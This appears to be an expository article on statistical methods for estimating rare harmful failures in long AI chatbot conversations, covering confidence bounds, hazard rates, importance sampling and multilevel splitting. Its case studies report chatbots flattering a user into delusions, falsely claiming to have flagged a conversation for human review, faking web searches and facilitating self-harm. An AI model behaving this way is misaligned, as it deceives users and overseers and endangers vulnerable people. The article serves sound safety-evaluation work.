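# Estimating the Probability of Rare Harmful Behavior in Long AI Interactions

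## What is estimated, and why counting failures is not enough

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes a reply by randomly drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. The same request can therefore get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the worst answers have become rare. Measuring how rare they are is hardest for long conversations, where some failures appear only after dozens of exchanges.

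Engineers in other fields have long had to estimate the probability of rare failures. Structural engineers need the probability that a tower fails in an earthquake, and nuclear engineers need the probability that a reactor's protection system does not respond when needed. Neither group can wait for enough accidents to estimate these probabilities by counting. Reliability engineers instead use methods made for rare failures, chiefly importance sampling, multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method, which concentrate sampling on failures and then correct the estimate to account for this. Researchers have been trying these methods on large language models since 2024.

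### The probability of a failure in one conversation

The quantity to estimate is the probability that a conversation contains a failure. It has a definite value only after the tester specifies four things. The first is the AI model, with its instructions and sampling settings. The second is the user model, which is the assumed distribution of what users say at each turn. In simulations, a second language model often plays the user. The third is the failure event, which must be described precisely (for instance, "the assistant reveals another customer's address"). The fourth is the judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and which decides whether a finished conversation contains that event.

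Write a conversation of T turns as x = (u_1, a_1, …, u_T, a_T), where u_t is the user's message at turn t and a_t is the AI model's reply. Its probability is the product, over all the turns, of two factors:

(probability that the user model produces u_t, given everything before it) × (probability that the AI model produces a_t, given everything before it, including u_t)

Let f(x) equal 1 if the judge finds the failure event in x, and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then the expected value of f:

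p = P(f(X) = 1) = E[f(X)]

Lipkis and Agogino (2023) use the same construction in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, for a system subject to random disturbances over T steps. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) count a structure as failed if its response crosses a threshold at any moment of the simulated earthquake. By the same convention, a conversation fails if any one reply crosses the threshold for harm, even if all the others are good.

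Software engineers call the user model an operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, stress that the same software can show very different reliability under different patterns of use. So a model's failure rate is meaningful only if we specify who is using it. They add that, because software has memory, its success may depend on the whole sequence of inputs since the last reset, and they warn that the usual assumption of independent trials breaks down in long contexts. Treating the whole conversation as a single random draw avoids this problem, because the turns within it can depend on one another in any way. Only separate conversations need to be independent, which is reasonable if the product carries no memory from one to the next.

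### Per turn, per conversation, across all users

"One in a million" can describe several quantities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed request. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. This gives a rate per turn, averaged over the situations users create. Neither number is the probability that a conversation goes wrong at some point.

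The risk across all users depends on the number of conversations. In M independent conversations, the expected number of failures is M × p, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^M. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, because some days have more than one and others have none.

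Actual volumes are much larger. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The daily total is probably higher now. ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users then, and in July 2026 CTV News reported that OpenAI had passed 1 billion active users across its products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that users send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start. Even at the 2025 volume, a harm with probability 10⁻⁶ per message would occur 2,500 times a day. If 10⁻⁶ is instead the probability per conversation, and conversations average ten user messages (a round number for the arithmetic), there would be 250 failures a day. A safety claim that doesn't specify whether its probability is per message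 or per conversation can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten here, and by more for longer conversations.

### Direct sampling and its cost

The obvious way to estimate p is to run N conversations, count the k failures, and report k/N. This is direct sampling, or naive Monte Carlo. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole test it averages out to p. Its accuracy takes three lines to derive, and Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives the derivation in full. Because f is either 0 or 1, f² = f, so the variance of a single result is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent results divides the variance by N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate as a fraction of the true value:

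relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) for small p

Np is the expected number of failures in the test, so the accuracy depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up. A 10% relative error takes about a hundred failures, which means a million conversations at p = 10⁻⁴ and about 10⁸ at p = 10⁻⁶. If each of those 10⁸ conversations has a hundred turns, the AI model must write ten billion replies and the judge must read them. ChatGPT's users sent about that many messages in four days in mid-2025.

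An advantage of direct sampling is that the formula for its relative error includes neither the length of the conversation nor the number of possible conversations. Beck and Zuev point out that the shape of the failure region doesn't matter either, so the relative error is the same whether the failures lie in one cluster or in a thousand scattered ones. More sophisticated methods lose this advantage, which is why, as Zuev notes, engineers often use direct sampling to check them.

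The approach works well for harms that are merely uncommon. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series and could report misbehavior at rates of a few per 100,000. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the binomial formula, the chance that it does not appear is about 90%.

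### What a clean test proves

Most tests for severe harms end with no failures. The estimate k/N is then zero, which is not credible. The standard remedy is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is the failure probability p at which the chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is 5%. Any larger p would make such a low count even less likely, so the method rules it out.

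The probability of seeing no failures in N conversations is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is very nearly 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the "rule of three". No failures in 10,000 conversations gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 3,300. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7 × 10⁻⁴.

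Researchers in medicine and transport have already used this kind of reasoning. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 paper by Eypasch and colleagues that advocated reporting upper bounds on the risk of surgical and other complications that had not yet occurred. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, applied it to driverless cars. New York taxis had one critical crash per 134 million miles, so a car maker that wants 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe must drive them about 401 million miles without a critical crash.

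*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates what existing AI test suites can support. If a model safely answers every prompt in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. A model with a true harm rate of one in a thousand would still answer all 520 safely 59% of the time. The table compares how much testing is needed for a clean-test bound and for an actual estimate. The first four figures in the last column are Kaur's, and the rest follow from the formulas above.

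| True rate or target bound | Conversations for a 10% relative error | Failure-free conversations for a 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 million | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 million | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 100 million | about 3 million |

Bounding a rate therefore takes about one-thirtieth as many conversations as estimating it. But the right-hand column assumes that no failure occurs, and a system whose true rate is one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million conversations without a failure. To have a good chance of passing, a system needs a true rate well below the bound. At one in 10 million, it passes about 74% of the time.

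Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift anyone's opinion between two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. N clean conversations favor the lower rate by a factor that depends on N × p and is close to 1 when N × p is small. With 10,000 clean conversations and p = 10⁻⁶, the odds move by half a percent. Kaur calculates that a benchmark of 100,000 independent trials cannot halve the odds of the higher rate when p is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, even if every trial is clean. This limit would move, according to Kaur, if there were a way to elicit failures with effort that grows more slowly than 1/p, which is what rare-event methods aim to provide.

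### Counting the right trials

Every figure so far assumes N independent trials, and it is easy to overcount them. Kaur counts a hundred probes from an expert attacker as one trial when each probe is adapted to the last reply. A hundred-turn conversation is also one trial. A test of 100 such conversations contains 10,000 replies, but its rule-of-three bound on the failure probability per conversation is 3 in 100, not 3 in 10,000.

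Published results sometimes leave the unit unclear. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's early chatbot, which reported harmful responses in 4 cases among 328 prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the estimated rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would encounter.

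Correlation between trials causes a similar problem. Suppose a tester builds 10,000 simulated conversations by running each of 400 scenarios 25 times. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the test provides about as much information as 2,900 independent conversations. Kaur cautions against putting the reduced number straight into the Clopper-Pearson formula and recommends modeling the correlation itself. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) raises the same concern about sending one prompt many times, since shared server conditions may correlate the replies and make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

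### Estimates, intervals and calibrated bounds

A point estimate is a single best guess. The choice of formula hardly matters when failures are plentiful, but it matters a great deal when there are none. For zero failures in 10,000 conversations, three methods give different estimates from the same data because they make different assumptions. The formula k/N gives 0. Williams and colleagues add half a failure to the count to keep their ratios finite, which would give 5 × 10⁻⁵. Beck and Zuev describe a Bayesian reading that starts by treating all values of p as equally plausible, and the average of the resulting distribution is 10⁻⁴.

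A confidence interval gives a range for p rather than a single estimate, and the confidence level describes the procedure that produced the range. If testers repeated the whole test many times, 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true p. The textbook approximation, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, contains the true p less often than that when events are rare. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0.

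For a decision about releasing a model, only the upper end of the interval matters. An upper bound on p is calibrated if it is correct as often as its confidence level implies, so a 95% bound should fall below the true p in about one test in twenty. The Clopper-Pearson bound is slightly cautious. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on controlling the error rate of language models' answers, includes a proof that this bound covers the true risk with at least the stated probability. The 95% bound falls below the true p only when the failure count is so low that, under the true p, counts that low have a total probability under 5%, so this happens less than 5% of the time. Too much caution makes a bound less useful, and a bound of 1, though never wrong, gives no information about p.

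In this literature, "calibration" has a second meaning, which Williams and colleagues use: how close a forecast rate is to the rate observed after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, and they attribute the gap mainly to differences between the test environment and the live product. A confidence interval for sampling error would not have covered that gap. A bound on p holds only for the user model, environment and judge used in the test, so errors in any of them need separate treatment.

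Even the sampling guarantee depends on how the tester decides when to stop. The Clopper-Pearson limit assumes that the number of conversations, N, was fixed in advance. Suppose a tester needs a 95% bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and plans 10,000 conversations, but extends the test to about 15,800 if exactly one failure occurs, because a single failure in that many would still satisfy the formula. A system whose true rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, so it passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and allowing further extensions would raise the chance of passing again.

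Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, construct an upper bound on the probability that the next run contains a failure unlike any seen so far. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it. In their setup, each run begins with an independent draw from a fixed distribution of tasks, and its output may be an agent's entire trajectory. This probability is a narrower target than p. Developers who fix each failure as they find it may care more about it, but it can be close to zero while a familiar failure keeps occurring at a steady rate.

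Importance sampling and related methods produce weighted averages or products of fractions instead of simple counts, so the Clopper-Pearson argument no longer applies. A method may give an excellent point estimate of a one-in-a-million risk without giving an upper bound with a known error rate.

### Hazard: when in the conversation the failure comes

The single number p also hides the timing of failures. The hazard at turn t, written h_t, is the probability that the failure occurs at that turn, given that it has not occurred before. A conversation gets through its first turn without failure with probability 1 − h_1, through its second with probability (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2), and so on. The probability of a failure somewhere in T turns is therefore

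P = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_T)

When all the hazards are small, P is close to their sum. The formula does not require the turns to be independent, because each hazard is conditional on no failure in earlier turns.

Suppose the hazard is 10⁻⁶ at each of turns 1 to 50 and 10⁻⁴ at each of turns 51 to 100. The first 50 turns contribute 50 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.005% to the probability of failure, and the last 50 contribute 50 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.5%. The probability that a hundred-turn conversation fails is therefore about 0.5%, or one in 200, and a test that stops at turn 50 covers only about a hundredth of that risk.

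Suppose a tester runs 10,000 of these fifty-turn conversations. The expected number of failures is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is about 61%. If there are none, the tester reports a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. This is correct for fifty-turn conversations, but the true risk over a hundred turns is about seventeen times that bound. A tester who knew the fifty-turn risk exactly and doubled it to allow for the extra length would get 10⁻⁴, which is still too low by a factor of fifty. If the tester had instead used the same half-million replies for 5,000 hundred-turn conversations, about 25 of them would have failed.

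The overall risk from late turns depends on how many users reach them, so the user model has to include when people stop. If every conversation reaches turn 50 but only one in a hundred continues to turn 100, the late turns add 0.01 × 0.5% = 0.005% to the overall risk, the same as the early turns. The failure probability per conversation is then about one in 10,000, and half of all failures happen to the 1% of users who continue.

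## How failures build up in a long conversation

The hundred-turn example assumed that the hazard rises a hundredfold after turn 50. Whether real hazards rise similarly depends on what happens in long conversations. In one of the best-documented cases, Allan Brooks talked with ChatGPT for about three weeks in May 2025 and came to believe that the fate of the world rested on him.

### The Brooks transcript

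Brooks runs a small business in Ontario, Canada, and had no history of mental illness. His lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT helped him with emails and other work for nearly two years and then changed "without warning" (Tech Justice Law Project, *Amended Complaint*, 2025). *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation that followed ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger.

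Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained Brooks's permission to analyze the transcripts. Adler reports that ChatGPT also encouraged Brooks to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report security flaws to the US National Security Agency (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). Brooks broke free with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini, and then asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT said several times that it had done so and that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such function.

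Adler also ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers on parts of the transcript. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built and released them as part of a study of emotional use of the chatbot, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (2025) reports that in one sample of 200 messages, the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" with the user in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages. Futurism adds that more than 90% affirmed the user's "uniqueness". Adler told Nolan that OpenAI therefore had tools that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

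These frequencies show how common the behavior was, but not whether it increased. An overall rate of 85% could reflect a steady rate or a climb from 70% to 100%. A flag that appears on nearly every message is also a poor measure of how close a conversation is to serious harm, because it appears about as often on mild days as on the worst ones.

The time of failure also depends on which event the tester chooses. In this conversation, the assistant endorsed a false scientific discovery early on, so most of the transcript comes after that event. It falsely claimed to have alerted its developer only after Brooks had stopped believing in the discovery, so a tester who chose that event would treat the weeks of agreement as the lead-up to the failure.

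### Longer conversations and weaker safeguards

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the post's example, ChatGPT may correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates the safeguards. The post doesn't report how often this happens or after how many messages the safeguards begin to weaken.

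According to The Decoder, OpenAI says it has since updated GPT-5 to be over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for cases in which risk emerges over time. A 95% success rate on deliberately hard cases still allows up to one failure in twenty, and we can't use it to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use unless we know how often such cases arise. Long-running agents raise a similar problem. When OpenAI let staff use an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, monitoring revealed unwanted behavior that its existing evaluations had missed.

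*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the largest set of comparable transcripts, 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labeled each message, and its labels agreed with the human majority in 77.9% of a validation sample. Sycophancy (flattery and uncritical agreement) appeared in over 70% of the chatbots' messages, so the high rate of sycophancy in Brooks's transcript is typical of such cases.

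In these conversations, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at comparable points. This is a correlation, but if the exchanges that raise the hazard also keep people talking, a user model that ends conversations at random will produce too few of the long, risky ones.

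The logs also make it harder to treat a single conversation as the unit. Their 4,761 conversations have a median length of 14 messages and a mean of about 82. Some spirals ran through many separate chats, and one user repeatedly pasted in a message meant to restore the chatbot's personality, so such chats are not independent draws. For this kind of harm, the better unit may be a user's whole history over some weeks, which takes far more computation to simulate.

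### When failures occur

Transcripts of harmful behavior are too few and too selectively collected to show when in a conversation failures usually happen. Researchers have instead measured the timing of more ordinary failures, which are common enough to count.

*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied failed runs from five datasets. Three language models read each run from beginning to end and rated every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. The researchers called a turn highly relevant if its average rating was at least 4.

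| Type of interaction | Highly relevant turns | Position of the first one (share of the run completed) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4.7% | 72.9% |
| Appointment booking | 5.4% | 83.6% |
| Persuading someone to donate | 9.0% | 59.0% |
| Agent using apps and tools | 11.3% | 62.8% |
| Agent acting in a text-based household | 9.5% | 68.6% |

Between 65.5% and 75.7% of turns had an average rating of 2 or less. As a check, human annotators rated 50 of the runs. They also found that relevant turns were few and came late, and their ratings correlated moderately to strongly with the models' ratings (0.49 to 0.74).

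The results suggest that testing only the opening turns would miss many of the failures. But these are failures to complete a task, not harmful replies. The raters also knew how each run ended, and hindsight can make a late mistake look decisive when an earlier one had already made failure likely. Some failures appear late because a customer who gives up ends the conversation, which puts the turn that drove the customer away near the end. The positions also don't give a hazard, which would require counting the runs that reached each turn without failing, including those that eventually succeeded.

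Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied it to nine language models. Each conversation began with a factual question that the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages meant to make it change its answer, such as appeals to emotion or to expert opinion. A conversation failed when the model gave its first wrong answer.

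Li and colleagues conclude that the risk accelerates as the conversation goes on, and a rough calculation from their test set supports this. Of 140 conversations, 88 failed within eight turns, an average hazard of about 12% per turn. At a constant hazard, the average failure would have come at about turn 3.9, but it came at turn 5.7, so later turns were more dangerous. However, every turn brought new pressure, so the rise reflects repeated challenges and not length alone.

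The hazard follows different patterns in other tasks. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model could take a small reward, ending the run, or wait for a larger one. Over 84,540 runs with eight models, 6.2% took the small reward at the outset and 17.6% took it at some point. The average hazard over the later steps was therefore only about 0.7%, roughly a ninth of the initial hazard. Some models had a nearly flat hazard, some had an early spike and some had two peaks.

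The hazard in pooled data can fall even when no individual conversation becomes safer as it goes on. Suppose half of all conversations have a constant hazard of 10% per turn and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.1%. The pooled hazard is about 5% at the first turn and 0.16% at the fiftieth, because nearly all the risky conversations have failed by then. The early loss of risky conversations can also hide a real increase in hazard within individual conversations.

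The explanations that models wrote before taking the reward also changed over time. Impulse or craving accounted for 42.6% of explanations in the first six steps but only 16.0% in the last six. In those last steps, weighing costs and benefits was the most common type, and fatigue made up 19.7%. Bogdanov and colleagues treat the explanations as behavior, not as evidence of the real cause. Still, the change suggests that models can reach the same failure in several ways, and that a method tuned to early failures may miss late ones.

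### Gradual and sudden failures

The methods in the coming sections depend less on the shape of the hazard than on whether a conversation that is going to fail looks different beforehand. Let q_t be the probability that a conversation will eventually fail, given everything in it up to turn t. It starts at q_0 = p, the failure probability per conversation, and becomes 1 when a failure occurs.

In a gradual failure, q rises in stages. It might start at p = 10⁻⁶, reach 10⁻⁵ when the user first mentions a grand theory, 10⁻³ when the model endorses it, and 10⁻¹ when the user proposes to act on it. Few conversations can take this path, because the average of q over all conversations must stay equal to p. At any given turn, at most one in ten can have a q of 10⁻⁵ or more. If all the failures come from that tenth, a tester who can recognize those conversations can concentrate on them. Multilevel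 splitting does this by copying the runs that come closest to failure. It needs a score that at least roughly tracks q.

In a sudden failure, q stays near its starting value until the harmful reply. For example, an unlucky draw of a few tokens might turn a refusal into compliance. Beforehand, the conversation looks like any other, so copying the most suspicious conversations brings the tester no closer to a failure.

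Failures can be sudden even when the hazard rises with conversation length. In the hundred-turn example, every conversation had the same higher hazard after turn 50, so nothing at turn 79 would distinguish a conversation that fails at turn 80 from the rest. The tester would know to run long conversations but not which ones to copy.

Many cases are mixed, because the user's message can cause the jump. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases after a user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Such a disclosure could raise q from a tiny value to about a tenth in one step. A tester can still sample more conversations that contain such messages and correct for the oversampling, but only after thinking of the message or finding it in real data.

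### How much warning there is

The best evidence on the share of each type comes from attempts to predict failures. Li and colleagues built a monitor that estimates, after each turn, the risk of a wrong answer within the next two turns. It raised an alert before 76% of the failures, with a median lead of two turns. It also raised an alert in 19% of the conversations that did not fail. The other 24% of failures came without an alert. This figure is only a rough estimate of the share of sudden failures, because a better monitor might have caught some of them, and some of this monitor's alerts may have been right by chance.

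By the same figures, an alert of this quality would help little with rare events. It is four times as common in failing conversations as in safe ones (76% against 19%), so it multiplies the odds of failure by four. If one conversation in a million failed, those with an alert would have a failure risk of about four in a million. A splitting method would need a score that could narrow that group to riskier and riskier conversations many times over.

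Choosing the signal is also difficult. The monitor relies partly on semantic drift, the distance in meaning between messages. Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change from one user message to the next sharply raised the hazard, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Greater total drift appeared to protect against failure, yet they also describe the quarter of conversations with the most total drift as the high-risk group, with a median survival of 4.2 turns. These two findings are hard to reconcile. Part of the apparent protection may arise because total drift can only grow, so conversations that survive longer accumulate more of it. A tester who used total drift as a score could end up copying the wrong conversations.

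Baidya and colleagues also trained predictors on partial runs. A simple predictor gave early but less accurate warnings. Adding a signal for individual turns that point to failure improved the best accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% in customer support, but only from 64.7% to 67.6% in the persuasion chats. This signal rose much later, so the more reliable warnings tend to come late, and the amount of warning differs between tasks.

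All these failures are common, and the split between gradual and sudden failures may be different for rare harmful ones. None of the studies measures what share of severe, one-in-a-million failures is gradual. That share can't be estimated from the delusion logs, because the people who supplied them had been through long spirals. Someone who received a single dangerous answer in an otherwise normal chat would not have been in the sample.

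The Brooks transcript gives no failure rate, because it became known for going so badly wrong and nobody has counted the comparable conversations that did not. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals after lengthy chatbot conversations, but this is only a minimum, and the number of people at similar risk is unknown. Santa Clara University discusses OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million weekly users. That estimate measures the condition of users, not how often ChatGPT's replies made it worse.

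## The three methods worked through on one small system

We model a conversation as a random walk on levels 0 to 20, where a higher level means the conversation is closer to a harmful reply. The walk starts at level 1. At each step the level rises by one with probability 0.3 or falls by one with probability 0.7. At level 0 the user leaves and the run ends safely, and at level 20 the run fails. This model is far simpler than a real conversation, but we can calculate its failure probability exactly and check every estimate against that value.

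Let h(i) be the probability that a run now at level i eventually fails. Then h(0) = 0 and h(20) = 1, and for the levels in between, looking one step ahead gives

h(i) = 0.3 h(i+1) + 0.7 h(i−1)

Rearranging this shows that each increase, h(i+1) − h(i), is 7/3 times the one before it. Adding up the increases gives

h(i) = ((7/3)^i − 1) / ((7/3)^20 − 1)

The failure probability is therefore p = h(1) = 5.83 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 17 million. Direct sampling would need about 1.7 × 10⁹ runs to reach a 10% relative error.

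Failures in this system develop gradually, because each new level a run reaches multiplies its chance of eventual failure by at least 7/3. Failing runs also look very different from ordinary ones. An ordinary run lasts 2.5 steps on average, while a failing run takes about 44, with about 31 rises and 12 falls.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from an altered system, called the proposal, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the alteration. Beck and Zuev date the idea to shortly after the invention of Monte Carlo simulation.

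Write P(x) for the probability of a complete run x in the original system and Q(x) for its probability under the proposal. As before, f(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is a sum over all possible runs, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves it unchanged:

p = Σ f(x) P(x) = Σ f(x) [P(x)/Q(x)] Q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of f(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over runs drawn from the proposal. The ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the weight of the run. To estimate this average, the tester draws N runs from the proposal, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by N. The estimate is unbiased for any proposal that gives a positive probability to every possible failing run.

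For the random walk, a natural proposal is to swap the two probabilities, so that the level rises with probability 0.7 and falls with probability 0.3. Each rise then multiplies the weight by 0.3/0.7 = 3/7, and each fall multiplies it by 7/3. A failing run has exactly 19 more rises than falls, so after cancellation every failing run has the same weight:

w = (3/7)^19 = 1.02 × 10⁻⁷

Under the proposal, 4/7 of the runs fail, and 4/7 × 1.02 × 10⁻⁷ gives the correct probability, 5.83 × 10⁻⁸. The tester only has to estimate the fraction 4/7. The relative error after N runs is √(0.75/N), so 75 runs are enough to bring it down to 10%.

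An even better proposal exists in theory. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, give its formula:

Q*(x) = f(x) P(x) / p

This proposal produces only failing runs, in the same proportions as the original system. Every run has weight p, so the estimate has zero variance and a single run gives the exact answer. But the formula contains p, the number the tester is trying to find. For the walk we know p, so we can work out Q*. It is another random walk, which rises from level i with probability 0.3 × h(i+1)/h(i). This probability is 1 at level 1 (a failing run can't fall to 0), 0.79 at level 2 and 0.73 at level 3, and from level 5 upward it is within 0.01 of 0.7. The swapped walk works so well because it is close to this ideal.

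A proposal that produces still more failures can make the estimate worse. With a rise probability of 0.9, 89% of runs fail, but the variance of the estimate is infinite. Most runs go almost straight up, and most of the failing runs have weights below 5 × 10⁻⁹. Much of the true failure probability comes from runs with a dozen or so falls, which this proposal seldom produces and which have very large weights. A small test would therefore usually underestimate the failure probability. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, make the general point that hitting the failure region more often does not by itself give a better estimate than direct sampling.

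### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting changes where runs begin without changing the system's probabilities. It comes from nuclear physics. In 1951, Kahn and Harris simulated particles passing through matter. They split a particle in two whenever it entered a more important region, and gave each copy half the original weight. In *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (1999), Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues worked out when the method is efficient. Their main examples were overflowing queues in computer and telephone networks.

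To reach level 20, the walk must first reach level 2, then level 3, and so on. The failure probability is therefore a product of 19 conditional probabilities:

p = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_19

Here p_i is the probability that a run at level i reaches level i+1 before it falls to 0. The exact solution gives p_i = h(i)/h(i+1). The first four values are 0.30, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.42, and the rest are close to 3/7, or about 0.43. None of them is small, so direct sampling can estimate each one with few runs. At stage i, the tester starts n runs at level i and records the fraction that reach level i+1. The estimate is the product of the 19 fractions. Because the stages are independent here, the expected value of this product is the product of the p_i, so the estimate is unbiased.

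The error follows from the formula for direct sampling. The squared relative error of a single stage is (1 − p_i)/(n p_i). For a product of independent estimates with small errors, the squared relative errors approximately add up:

(relative error)² ≈ (1/n) × Σ (1 − p_i)/p_i

For this walk the sum is 26.8. A 10% relative error therefore requires n = 26.8/0.01, or about 2,700 runs at each of the 19 stages. The total is about 51,000 partial runs, far more than importance sampling needed but about 34,000 times fewer than direct sampling.

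In return, splitting requires less knowledge of the system. Importance sampling requires the tester to choose a good proposal and calculate the probability of every run under both distributions. Splitting needs only a score and a simulator that can continue from a saved point. *Efficiently Answering Durability Prediction Queries* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) stresses this advantage for black-box models such as neural networks, and reports using about a tenth of the computation of direct sampling. The paper also warns that standard splitting makes strong assumptions about the process and gives wrong estimates if testers apply it blindly.

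**Copies instead of stages.** Glasserman and colleagues analyze a version that splits each run into R copies when it first reaches a new level. The best R is about 1/p_i, so that on average one copy reaches the next level. For our walk this is 7/3. If the tester rounds down to two copies, the runs tend to die out, and one starting run leads to an average of only 0.015 arrivals at level 20. With three copies it leads to about 23, and the number of runs to simulate grows with every level. Choosing randomly between two and three copies, so that the average is 7/3, solves both problems. One of the queues in the paper happens to have the same ideal value, 2.33. Rounding to two gave an average of 0.001 arrivals at the top, and choosing randomly between two and three raised this to 0.44.

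**Fixed and adaptive levels.** The walk has obvious levels, but in most problems the tester must choose them. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) points out that the variance is smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal, but testers rarely know in advance which levels would achieve this. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Cérou and Guyader introduced in 2007, sets the levels during the test. It begins with n complete runs, ranks them by the highest score each one reached, and discards the lowest. It replaces each discarded run by copying a surviving run up to the point where that run first passed the discarded score, then continuing from there with new random draws. If it discards K of n runs, it multiplies the estimate by (n − K)/n. It repeats these steps until the surviving runs have reached the top level.

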